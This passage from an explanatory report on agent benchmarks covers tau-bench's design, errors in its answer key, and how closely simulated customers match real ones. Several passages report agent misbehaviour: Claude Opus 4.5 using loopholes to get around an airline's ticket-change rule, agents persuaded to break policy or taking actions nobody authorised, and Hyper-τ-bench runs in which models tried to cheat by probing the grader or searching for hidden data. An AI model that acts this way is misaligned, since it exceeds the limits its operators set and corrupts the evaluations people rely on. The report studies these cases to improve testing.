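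Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could raise a benchmark's score by meeting the easy criteria first. They argue that the benchmark would still be better than one that meets none of them. That is true, but it doesn't help someone choose between a well-documented benchmark with wrong answers and a badly documented one with right answers.

The weights would matter more if governments relied on such scores. Reuel and colleagues suggest that regulators could accept a benchmark as proof of compliance only if it reaches a minimum score. They also point out that Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), included both MMLU and GPQA even though they differ in quality. Four of the people who wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist worked at the institute. A list of essential items would suit a regulator better than an average score,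 because good documentation could not make up for a grader that accepts wrong answers.

Reviewers also disagree about whether a benchmark meets an item. Bean and colleagues had 46 papers reviewed twice and measured agreement with a statistic called kappa. For a question with q possible answers, it is:

kappa = (share of matching answers − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q)

The agreement score is 0 if reviewers agree no more often than chance, and 1 if they always agree. The average was 0.524. On a yes-or-no question, this means two reviewers gave the same answer about 76% of the time. Some of these disagreements cancel out over 445 papers, so the overall percentages are more reliable than the verdict on any one benchmark.

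Even a single paper can apply an item inconsistently. Zhu and colleagues criticise WebArena in their main text for using a judging model without checking its accuracy, but their detailed assessment gives WebArena the point for that item because its makers did measure the judge's accuracy.

Nobody has shown that benchmarks with high checklist scores give more useful results. SWE-bench Verified met all ten items on task validity in 2025, yet OpenAI later found serious faults in at least 82 of its 500 tasks. One item requires that every task have a solution, and the benchmark passed it because human developers had fixed every bug. But a fix shows only that the bug can be repaired, and the task's description may still omit details that the hidden tests require.

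Researchers can check statistically, without a checklist, whether a benchmark measures what its makers say it does. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two ideas from psychology. Under convergent validity, models that do well on one benchmark of mathematical reasoning should tend to do well on others. Under discriminant validity, scores on those benchmarks should agree less closely with scores on tests of other abilities. If scores on a reasoning benchmark correlate more strongly with scores on a vocabulary test than with scores on other reasoning tests, the benchmark is probably measuring the wrong thing.

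This method can reveal problems in a benchmark that seems well designed, but it needs several other benchmarks for comparison. Their results can also agree for reasons unrelated to quality. If a developer has trained a model on the tasks of five maths benchmarks, its scores on all five will rise together, even if it can't solve a new problem.

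## How does tau-bench test an agent in conversation, and where does it fall short?

Tau-bench tests an agent in a conversation, whereas most of the benchmarks in these audits give the agent one instruction and then leave it to work alone. The agent works for an online shop or an airline, and a user simulator plays the customer. The agent has to find out what the customer wants and help them without breaking the company's rules. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, released tau-bench in June 2024, followed by two larger versions, tau²-bench in June 2025 and tau³-bench in March 2026.

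### One customer with two problems

In one shop task, a customer has ordered a jigsaw puzzle and would like to exchange it for a different one. They also need to correct their address. The task has four parts:

- an instruction for the user simulator, which describes the customer and their wishes and which the agent never sees
- a policy for the agent, which sets out the shop's rules in ordinary English
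- tools for the agent, six that read the shop's database and seven that change it
- the correct final state of the database, which only the grader uses

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) prints parts of one conversation about this task. The customer says they have two problems, and the agent asks which one to deal with first. The agent has to identify the customer, find the right order among 1,000 in the database, and look up which other puzzles the shop sells. It offers a 500-piece puzzle and asks whether the customer wants it, and then the conversation moves on to the address.

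At the end, a program compares the shop's database with the correct final state. The attempt fails if the agent exchanged the puzzle but left the old address in place, or if it made an unwanted change. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer specific information, such as a refund amount. An attempt scores 1 if the database is right and the agent gave all the required information, and 0 otherwise.

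Grading the database makes a free-form conversation fairly easy to score. The customer may word a request differently each time, and agents may ask different questions, but the puzzle and the address should always end up the same in the database.

The rules also require the agent to refuse some requests. The airline's policy, for example, forbids changes to flights on a basic economy ticket. If a customer asks for such a change, the correct final database is identical to the initial one.

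In 2024, Yao and colleagues, who built the first version, reported that GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks and that its pass^8 was below 25% on the retail tasks.

### Customers who have to do part of the work

Customers of the shop and the airline only talk, but in technical support the customer often has to restart a device or change its settings. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has a telecom domain built around this situation. When a customer complains that their mobile data doesn't work, the agent can look up their contract and enable roaming on their line. But only the customer can read the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode, so the agent has to talk them through these steps.

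The user simulator therefore has 30 tools of its own for inspecting and operating a simulated phone. Barres and colleagues model the set-up as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which several parties act on the same world and each sees only part of it.

The phone also helps keep the simulator accurate, because the simulator can check the status bar instead of making up what it shows. Reviewers found simulator errors in 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 40% of shop conversations and 47% of airline conversations. Errors serious enough to prevent the agent from succeeding occurred in 6% of telecom, 12% of shop and 13% of airline conversations.

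People wrote the shop and airline tasks one at a time. In telecom, a program assembles tasks from small faults, each with three parts:

1. A set-up function causes the fault, for example by switching on airplane mode.
2. A solution lists the tool calls that repair it, here switching airplane mode off.
3. A check tests the result, for example whether the phone has a connection.

Barres and colleagues sorted the faults into 15 groups, putting faults that can't occur together in the same group. The program builds a task by taking at most one fault from each group. It then causes the faults, applies the solutions, and confirms that the task remains unsolved until the last repair, when every check passes. This produced 2,285 tasks, from which the researchers chose 114 with a balanced range of difficulty. The hardest need 12 actions.

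GPT-4.1 solved 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks, but only 34% in telecom. To find out whether the trouble lay in working out the repair or in guiding the customer, the researchers compared three set-ups:

| Set-up | What the agent gets | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | A customer who operates the phone | Find the repair and guide the customer |
| No user | A written summary of the problem, and all the tools | Find the repair |
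| Known plan | A customer, and a list of the correct tool calls | Guide the customer |

GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher and OpenAI's o4-mini 25 points higher when they had no customer to guide. Both also did better when they were given the plan than in the normal set-up, so they had trouble with the reasoning as well.

The gaps of 18 and 25 points probably slightly overstate how much communication hurts performance. The written summary includes what counts as success, which a customer might not mention, and the simulator caused some of the failures with a customer.

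On longer tasks, reasoning becomes a larger part of the problem. When a task needed more than seven actions, both models scored close to zero when working with a customer. Working alone raised their scores by less than 20 points, compared with 30 to 40 on short tasks.

The type of customer also affected how well agents did. Agents tended to do better with a patient 41-year-old office administrator than with a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming. When the simulator had no description of the customer, agents did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

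### A bank with 698 documents

In the older domains, the agent receives the policy at the start, but employees of a real company often have to find the relevant rule first. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated bank whose rules and products fill 698 documents. On average, a task requires information from 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls.

The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, so the agent can't use one without finding the right page. In one task, a customer has lost a wallet and asks the agent to freeze a bank card. Given the bank's rules and the card's transaction history, the agent should cancel the card instead.

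The researchers also wrote rules for how the customer reacts. In one of their examples, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer says that one has turned up in a jacket pocket, so an agent that planned everything at the start has to revise its plan.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5% of the 97 tasks. No model had a pass^4 above 13.4%. Shi and colleagues then gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, and the best result, by Claude Opus 4.5, was still only 39.7%. Searching was therefore only part of the difficulty, and the agents also misapplied rules they had been given.

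Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% by May, with a pass^4 of 20.6%. The model made fewer searches than GPT-5.2 (about 9 per task, compared with 19), but it targeted them better and searched again when the customer brought up something new. Many weaker models did everything the task required but also took an action the customer hadn't authorised, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside ordering a replacement card, which made the final database wrong.

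### Customers on a bad phone line

Tau³-bench also includes a voice version of the shop, airline and telecom tasks. The conversation is full-duplex, so both sides can speak and listen at the same time. Ray and colleagues divide it into slices, and in each one the agent and the simulated customer exchange exactly 200 milliseconds of audio. The simulation can pause between slices, so the model playing the customer can take time to produce a reply that still seems immediate.

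Customers in the realistic condition have various accents and call from noisy places over a poor connection. They cough, interrupt, say "mm-hmm" while the agent is speaking, or turn away to tell someone to wait. In the clean condition, they have American accents and wait their turn to speak.

The researchers tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 tasks. The agents solved 31–51% in the clean condition and 26–38% in the realistic one, while GPT-5 solved 85% of the tasks in text. Much of that gap comes from GPT-5's ability to reason at length before it answers, whereas a voice agent must respond quickly because a caller won't wait in silence. Text models that don't reason first score about 54%, according to Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (2026), so the best voice agent comes close to them in the clean condition.

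Identity checks cause many of the failures. If the agent mishears one letter of a name or email address, it can't find the customer's account, and the rest of the task fails. Accents lowered the score of xAI's agent by 38% but hardly affected Google's. A company whose customers have many accents wouldn't see this difference in an average score.

Ray and colleagues read the records of 91 failed calls and blamed the agent for 79–90% of them. Real calls may go wrong more often, because the simulated customer reads the agent's words as text and so never mishears them.

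### Passing by saying nothing

Zhu and colleagues tested tau-bench against their checklist and found that an agent that returns only empty responses passes 38% of the original airline tasks. It passes because many customers ask for things the airline doesn't allow, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing leaves the database unchanged and gets the same passing grade as one that politely refuses the request.

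That makes low scores hard to interpret. On Princeton's leaderboard for the original 50 tasks, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, four of the 13 agents score below 38%. They can probably do more than an agent that never replies, but they also make changes for customers whose requests they should have refused.

Refusals are still worth testing, since an agent that grants every request would cost the airline a lot of money. The grader could require the agent to tell the customer that the request isn't allowed. An agent that does nothing fails the generated telecom tasks, because the phone starts out faulty and stays that way until someone repairs it.

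### Wrong answers in the key

Half of the original airline tasks have other faults, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. Its team, led from Princeton, looked for tasks that almost no agent passed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Language models then judged from the logs whether the agent deserved to pass, and the researchers checked every task by hand. They found 25 faulty tasks:

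- In nine, the expected actions contradicted the policy the agent had received.
- In eight, the customer's instruction was ambiguous, so the conversation could go off course.
- In eight, the database or the grading contained an error.

Removing the faulty half of the tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that the agents' pass^5 on the faulty tasks was only about 1.6%, so the score rose because those tasks no longer counted, not because the agents did better on the rest.

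*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a team at Amazon, had already reported many of the same faults. It also examined which agent mistakes matter most in tau-bench and SWE-bench Verified. In tau-bench, each additional departure from a successful trajectory in a step that changes the environment cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and up to 96% on retail tasks. Part of this effect comes from the grading, since an agent fails the task if it makes a wrong database entry and doesn't reverse it.

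Tau³-bench includes more than 75 task fixes, many of them based on the Amazon team's work. The project's README lists four types: removing wrong expected actions, clarifying ambiguous instructions, changing impossible conditions, and specifying what the customer does if their first choice isn't available. Most descriptions agree that the fixes are to the shop and airline sections, which have about 165 tasks in total, so faults must have been common even if some tasks needed several fixes.

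### The customer who could change the ticket after all

Some of the repairs came from Anthropic, which had noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 was failing airline tasks in an unusual way. The tasks involved customers with basic economy tickets who needed to change their flights, in one case after a death in the family. The grader expected the agent to refuse. Claude found two ways round the rule instead:

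- It cancelled the ticket and made a new booking for the right date, since the rule banned only modifications.
- It upgraded the customer to a higher cabin, which the policy allowed, and then changed the flight, which the policy allowed for tickets in that cabin. Sometimes it also considered moving the customer back to the cheaper cabin afterwards.

In an engineering post, Anthropic says that Claude failed the test as written but found a better solution for the user. In the model's system card, a report on its testing, it also points out that Claude followed the letter of the policy but not its apparent purpose. Both descriptions can be right, because the customer got the flight they needed but the airline might have objected.

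Either way, the task is faulty, because the agent knows the airline's wishes only from the written policy, and two competent employees could read that policy differently. When Anthropic added a sentence saying that the airline wanted to block every way of making a change, Claude stopped using the loopholes.

Anthropic corrected these and other faults in the airline tasks and tested three of its models again:

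| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

The two newer models tied on the original tasks but were ten points apart on the corrected ones. A footnote in the system card gives Opus 4.5's original score as 67.9%. With only 50 tasks, a ten-point lead is five tasks, which at best suggests that one model is better. Anthropic made the corrections after studying its own model's failures and has an interest in them, but Sierra has since accepted several. Anthropic advised against using the airline section of tau²-bench to compare models.

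### Which domains are nearly solved

| Domain | Tasks | Earlier score | More recent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 115 | 74% (GPT-4.1, 2025) | 88.9% (Claude Opus 4.5, 2025) |
| Airline | 50 | 56% (GPT-4.1, 2025) | 79.9% (Claude Fable 5, October 2026) |
| Telecom | 114 | 34% (GPT-4.1, 2025) | 98.2% (Claude Opus 4.5, 2025) |
| Banking | 97 | 25.5% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max, December 2026) |
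| Voice, realistic calls | 278 | – | 38% (xAI's Grok, March 2026) |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 98.0% on the telecom tasks, so this part of the test no longer separates strong models. Scores have risen since 2025 partly because Anthropic improved the set-up, changing the simulator's prompt to stop simulated customers from ending the conversation wrongly.

Scores on the shop tasks also have little room to rise. If the simulator ruins about 12% of conversations, as it did in the check by Barres and colleagues, even a perfect agent would score about 88%. Anthropic used a different simulator, so this limit may not apply exactly to its score of 88.9%. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a database of benchmark results, lists the shop, airline and telecom tasks together as saturated.

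Claude Fable 5's airline score of 79.9% comes from OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline*. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, runs the test to check whether the same model works equally well with different providers, not to find the most capable model. The score is lower than the 87.8% Anthropic reported for the older Opus 4.5, but Anthropic used its own corrected version of the tasks and added advice to the agent's prompt.

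The top models still fail about half of the banking tasks. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* puts Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%, just behind Qwen3.8 Max. The gap between first and third place is less than one task, while the margin of error would be about 10 points if each model attempted each of the 97 tasks once.

Scores from different groups are hard to compare in any domain because the groups don't always use the same model to play the customer. Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.1, and *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on a training method, used Claude Opus 4.6.

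Grading also differs between versions of the benchmark. The original telecom tasks check only the final state, while the version from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also requires the correct tool calls. An agent that repairs the phone in an unexpected way could pass the original and fail the AISI version.

### What a good score leaves open

Tau-bench tests several things that single-instruction tests miss. The agent has to ask for missing information, handle requests that come up later, and refuse some of them. The design also includes repeated attempts, which are affordable. Barres and colleagues paid about $40 to run GPT-4.1 once on all the tasks in their three domains.

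Tau-bench only partly tests whether an agent follows the rules, because the grader mainly checks the final result. It detects a refund that the policy forbids, but not a skipped identity check.

The average score can also fail to show how often an agent gives in to a pushy customer. The Princeton-led team examined 13 valid airline tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for an exception to the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5 on the airline tasks, but the simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy roughly four times as often. A company would want to know this before letting either model handle refunds, since customers who learn that persistence works will probably try it more.

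The tests cover only four domains, all in customer service, which suits the business of Sierra and its clients. The voice tests reuse existing tasks, so they add no domains. A high score is weaker evidence of how well an agent would negotiate contracts or help someone write a report, because those tasks may have no single correct final state to compare with.

The tasks and their answers are also public, so a developer can train a model on them, deliberately or not. The code includes an interface for training agents in these environments, with separate tasks for training and testing. This is useful for research but makes the jump in telecom scores harder to interpret. Sierra could test new models on some of the 2,171 generated telecom tasks that it left out of the benchmark. This would catch a model that had memorised the 114 public tasks, but not one that had practised the same 15 groups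 of faults in other combinations.

In Sierra's *Hyper-τ-bench* (2026), the AI model being tested has to build a customer-service agent, which then serves customers. Some data is hidden from the model. Depending on the model, 17–42% of runs included at least one attempt to cheat, such as looking for the hidden data or probing the grader. *Hyper-τ-bench* reports that none succeeded.

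## Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Testing an agent in conversation can take thousands of conversations, and people are slow and expensive to hire. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 people to talk to nine language models about maths problems and pieces of writing. The 909 conversations lasted more than 20 minutes on average and cost about $10,000. Testing another model would mean recruiting people again, and a new group might rate the same model differently. The researchers' user simulators cost less than 3% as much and can play the same user for every agent.

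A simulator writes the user's messages during the conversation, and in some benchmarks it also grades the agent afterwards. In tau-bench, the model only writes the messages, and a program grades the agent. Two research groups tested how well such simulators stand in for people by giving tau-bench's tasks to human participants.

### The same tasks with 451 people

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in chats with an agent. Each participant received the kind of instruction that the simulator normally gets, and filled in a survey after the chat. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 different models as the customer. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

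The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with a simulator. Luck may have raised the second figure a little, since it is the highest of 31 simulator results, but the agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose models than with people. It succeeded less often with four models trained specially to imitate users or human conversation than with people. Zhou and colleagues think these four models were bad at following complicated instructions.

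The researchers compared people and simulators on four kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Measure | People | Simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Style | Messages with a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Giving information | Order numbers, email addresses and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
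| Reaction to errors | Messages that switch to another approach or request | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed only those, and later answered "I am not sure" when asked which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full, friendly sentences, confirmed the order number and refund method in one message, and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent looked up the wrong flight booking. The participant repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and moved on to something else.

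Simulated customers like GPT-4o make the agent's job easier, because it has less to find out and less anger to deal with. The evidence on reactions to errors is the weakest of the four, because the researchers searched all messages for certain words and phrases without checking that the agent had just made a mistake.

### An index of similarity

Zhou and colleagues combine their results into an index from 0 to 100. For each measure of behaviour, they compare the simulator's value M with the human value H:

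similarity = 100 × 2 × (the smaller of M and H) / (M + H)

Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages are very short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a similarity score of only 6.7. Scores like this are averaged to give one score for each of the four kinds of behaviour. The index is the mean of these four scores and two others, which measure how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's and how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people.

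The success-rate score uses a measure called calibration error. The researchers group the tasks by difficulty, then calculate:

calibration error = sum over difficulty levels of (share of tasks at that level × gap between success with simulators and with people)

Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. With a simulator, the agent solves 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. With people, it solves 70% and 50%. The overall success rate is 60% in both cases because the two 20-point gaps cancel out. The calibration error is still 20 points, because it counts the gap in each group separately.

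The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the three groups of participants with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating people. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1.

A simulated user can produce a realistic success rate without behaving much like a real user, and a benchmark's makers may care more about the success rate. As a simulated user, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 on the index, with low scores for style, clarification and reactions to errors. But its calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as the error between two groups of people.

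The index can also miss serious faults. A different team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), deliberately spoiled a simulator in ten ways in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. One version approved broken work, and another pursued the wrong goal. The team checked whether existing measures gave the spoiled versions lower scores. Three sets of measures from other studies caught five or six of the ten faults, and the behavioural part of the similarity index caught none. That part compares averages over many conversations, so a simulator can score well if its messages have the right length and tone, even when it asks for the wrong thing. The team's own measures caught all ten faults, but the team had also designed the faults.

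### When customers disagree with the grade

The survey also asked participants whether the agent had completed their task. They said yes in 70.6% of the conversations that tau-bench's program had marked as failed. Of the conversations it had marked as passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. So participants were about as likely to report success in conversations the program had failed as in those it had passed.

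Some of these customers were probably right, since tau-bench's answer key contains many errors. Others may have meant something different by success. One of the survey's answers was that the task had failed because of a policy the agent had clearly explained. The program passed 81% of the conversations with that answer, as it should when the correct outcome is a refusal. If the 33% includes such cases, part of the disagreement is only about what "success" means.

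Customers can also be wrong about whether an agent has succeeded, because they don't know the company's rules and have little reason to doubt an agent that says a refund is on its way. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three lay raters read 150 conversations from tau²-bench without knowing the outcomes. The raters were satisfied with 40 of the conversations, but the agent had failed the task in 23 of those, or 57.5%. The failure rate in the whole sample was 57.3%, so the raters' satisfaction didn't help predict whether the agent had succeeded. The raters agreed well with one another, so the result isn't just noise.

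That comparison relies on tau²-bench's own grades, which are sometimes wrong. The pattern is similar for maths problems, where the correct answer is clearer. Bodhwani and colleagues looked at 31 tutoring conversations from SimulatorArena that users had rated at least 8 out of 10, and the final answer was wrong in 12 of them.

A judging model does better with more information. Bodhwani and colleagues compared two ways of using one on a larger set of conversations, 40.2% of which had failed. One version received the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, and had to consider the company's policy. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed. The other received only the messages and rated how the conversation felt. Of the conversations it rated favorably, 32.7% had failed.

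The 70.6% figure therefore isn't the share of failed grades that were wrong. To find that share, someone who knows the policy would have to read the conversations and check the database. Participants are a better source on whether the agent understood them, asked too many questions or was tiring to deal with. The automatic grade covers none of this, and participants rated such qualities almost the same in passed and failed conversations.

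Models are poor substitutes for people in this second role. When GPT-5.1 filled in the survey, it rated the agent's human-likeness higher than participants did by 55% of the scale's length. Its overall rating was also higher, by 18% of the scale, but it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded.

### Other simulators and other customers

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first tested how much the choice of user simulator affects an agent's score. They ran all 115 retail tasks in tau-bench with GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent solved 67.0% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This 9-point range is larger than many leads on agent leaderboards.

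The researchers then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, defined by how often the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. On these tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with the simulator and 45.2% with the American participants.

The overall gap was about 5 points, but it was larger at some levels of difficulty, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulator but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks it had solved 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

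Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. If an agent fails all five attempts at a task, bad luck is often part of the reason, so it would probably do better in another five even with the same simulator. This could explain some of the improvement on the hardest tasks, but is less likely to explain the 21-point drop in the middle of the range.

Results also varied between groups of people. The American participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE):

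| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| – aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| – aged 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| – aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| – aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| – aged 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| – aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
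| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point difference between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant. Most groups had about 40 participants, but the oldest AAVE group had only 22, so its low figure is less certain. The study shows that a simulator can predict an agent's results better for one group than for another, but it can't show that dialect caused the gap, because the two American groups also differ in race.

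Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations of each kind to see who was at fault. With simulated customers, the agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures and the customer 40.0%. With people, the agent caused 24.5% and the customer 62.2%. Some of the participants' mistakes may come from the role-play. A participant told to exchange a skateboard and a garden hose can easily forget the hose, while someone who owned it would be more likely to remember. The agent's success rate may therefore be lower with participants than it would be with real customers.

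### Does the simulator follow its instructions?

A simulator could follow its instructions correctly even if it sounded nothing like a person. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tests whether simulators do what the benchmark tells them to do. Tau-bench's later versions instruct the simulator to give information only when the agent asks for it, to invent nothing, and to continue until it has achieved the customer's goal. Claude Opus 4.8 turned these rules and each task's own instructions into 2,141 criteria, about six per task, and judged the conversations against them. A simulator's score is the share of conversations in which it meets every criterion that applies.

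Jain and Sandhu tested seven simulators on 375 tasks, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The simulators' scores ranged from 59.9% to 86.4%. The agent's average success rate over the four domains ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. The choice of simulator caused almost all of this 15.2-point difference, and chance caused the rest. The simulator broke at least one instruction in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded.

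The most common fault was giving information too early. In one telecom task, the simulated customer opened with their name and phone number before the agent asked for them. On average, this fault changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points. But in successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the customer gave information too early, so it received the same score for less work.

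Simulated customers abandoned or changed their goal much less often, but when they did, the success rate fell by about 51 points. This fault is easier to notice because the agent fails more often. Other faults can go unnoticed in conversations that pass. In one such conversation, the simulated customer said they were turning off airplane mode but never did.

A high score here doesn't mean a simulator is realistic. Some real customers give their phone number in the first sentence, which would count as a fault in a simulator. The score also depends on a judging model that misses some faults. The simulator skipped a required action in 54 telecom conversations, and in 23 of them the judging model still marked every criterion as met.

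### Making simulators more human

Simulators are too polite and too helpful, so an obvious remedy is to tell them to behave differently. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, prompting it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and get frustrated when the agent made mistakes.

The share of simulated users' messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But the share that were uncertain rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and emotional messages became rarer. Overall, the similarity index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. The trial was small and used only one model and one prompt, so a better prompt might work.

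Seshadri and colleagues got mixed results from two simpler changes. Telling the simulator to use polite phrases sparingly reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a name and a city from the participants' country reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indians, raised it by 8.6 for Kenyans and made little difference for Nigerians.

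More elaborate methods can make a simulator sound very human. In *SWE-Together*, four annotators compared coding sessions with real and simulated users. They mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But even when a simulator sounds human, an agent's success rate with it may differ from its success rate with people.

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, show this with 483 of the human conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected. They compared tau²-bench's plain simulator with versions that use a persona, a description of how a particular customer behaves. PPol and RealUserSim are earlier methods of writing such personas, and CUE is the researchers' own. The table gives the gap between the agent's success rate with each simulator and its 61% success rate with people, in percentage points:

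| Simulator | Played by GPT-5.4 Mini | Played by Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Played by Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9 | 21 | 21 |
| PPol | 22 | 34 | 45 |
| RealUserSim | 11 | 32 | 43 |
| CUE | 9 | 12 | 35 |

PPol's conversations were much harder for a judging model to tell from human ones than the plain simulator's were, but its success rates were further from the human figure with all three models. CUE, which uses a model trained on about 170,000 conversations, brought success rates much closer to the human figure with Gemini, made no difference with GPT and moved them further away with Llama. Kantharuban and Mueller conclude that benchmark makers should compare success rates directly with those measured with real people.

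### Comparing agents with simulated users

The main argument for simulators is that they may be good enough for comparing agents. If every agent gets the same easy simulated customer, all the scores will be too high, but the best agent may still come first. The ranking is less reliable when agents differ in a skill that the customer makes unnecessary. For example, an agent that is good at drawing out missing details gains no advantage if the customer has already volunteered them.

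The two studies that gave tau-bench to people can't settle this, because each used only one agent. SimulatorArena offers some support for using simulated users. Dou and colleagues gave their simulator a profile of each real user, with details such as message length and knowledge of the subject. They grouped the conversations by model and by problem difficulty for maths tutoring or document type for writing, then compared the ratings from simulated conversations with those from real ones. The correlation was 0.77 for maths tutoring and 0.70 for writing. Some of that agreement may arise because hard problems get lower ratings from real and simulated users alike, whichever model is tested. The models also had no tools to use.

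*GAUGE* reports an even higher correlation, 0.94, between two rankings of 25 agents, one by a judging model and one by the automatic grade. But both rankings come from the same simulated conversations, so the correlation is evidence only about the judge, not the simulated customer. Even with this high correlation, when two agents' success rates were less than 10 points apart, the judge preferred the one with the lower rate 31% of the time.

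In the most direct test, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ranked nine agents by how users had reacted in about 1,000 real sessions per agent, in which people built things such as web apps and games. They then ranked the same agents with six simulators. The best simulator, from SimulatorArena, put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users had. A simulator running on the newer Claude Sonnet 5 matched real users on 26 pairs, but with only nine agents, that difference could be luck. Tau²-bench's simulator had a lower agreement score than either, though it was designed for customer service and might do better there.

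Simulators are therefore useful for finding large differences between agents and for checking quickly whether a change has broken something. Zhou and colleagues recommend using them for broad comparisons, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard ones. The benchmark's makers would then report whether the ranking and main conclusions stay the same with people. Seshadri and colleagues also recommend using several simulators and, where possible, people from different backgrounds.

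At SimulatorArena's price of $11 per conversation, 100 human conversations with each of two agents would cost about $2,200. If both agents succeed about half the time, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 14 points, which is small enough to confirm a 20-point lead. Confirming a lead of just over 5 points would take nearly 800 conversations with each agent and cost about $17,000.

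## What do other dynamic benchmarks add?

In tau-bench, most surprises come from the customer, and little else changes unless the agent or the customer does something. Agents at work also face deadlines, late deliveries and colleagues who know things that nobody has written down. Five other benchmarks each add a different kind of change:

- In Gaia2, time passes and events occur while the agent works.
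- In TheAgentCompany, simulated colleagues have information the agent needs.
- In UserBench, users reveal their preferences a little at a time.
- In Vending-Bench, the agent runs one business for months of simulated time.
- In ARC-AGI-3, the agent has to discover the rules of a game by playing it.

### A clock that keeps running

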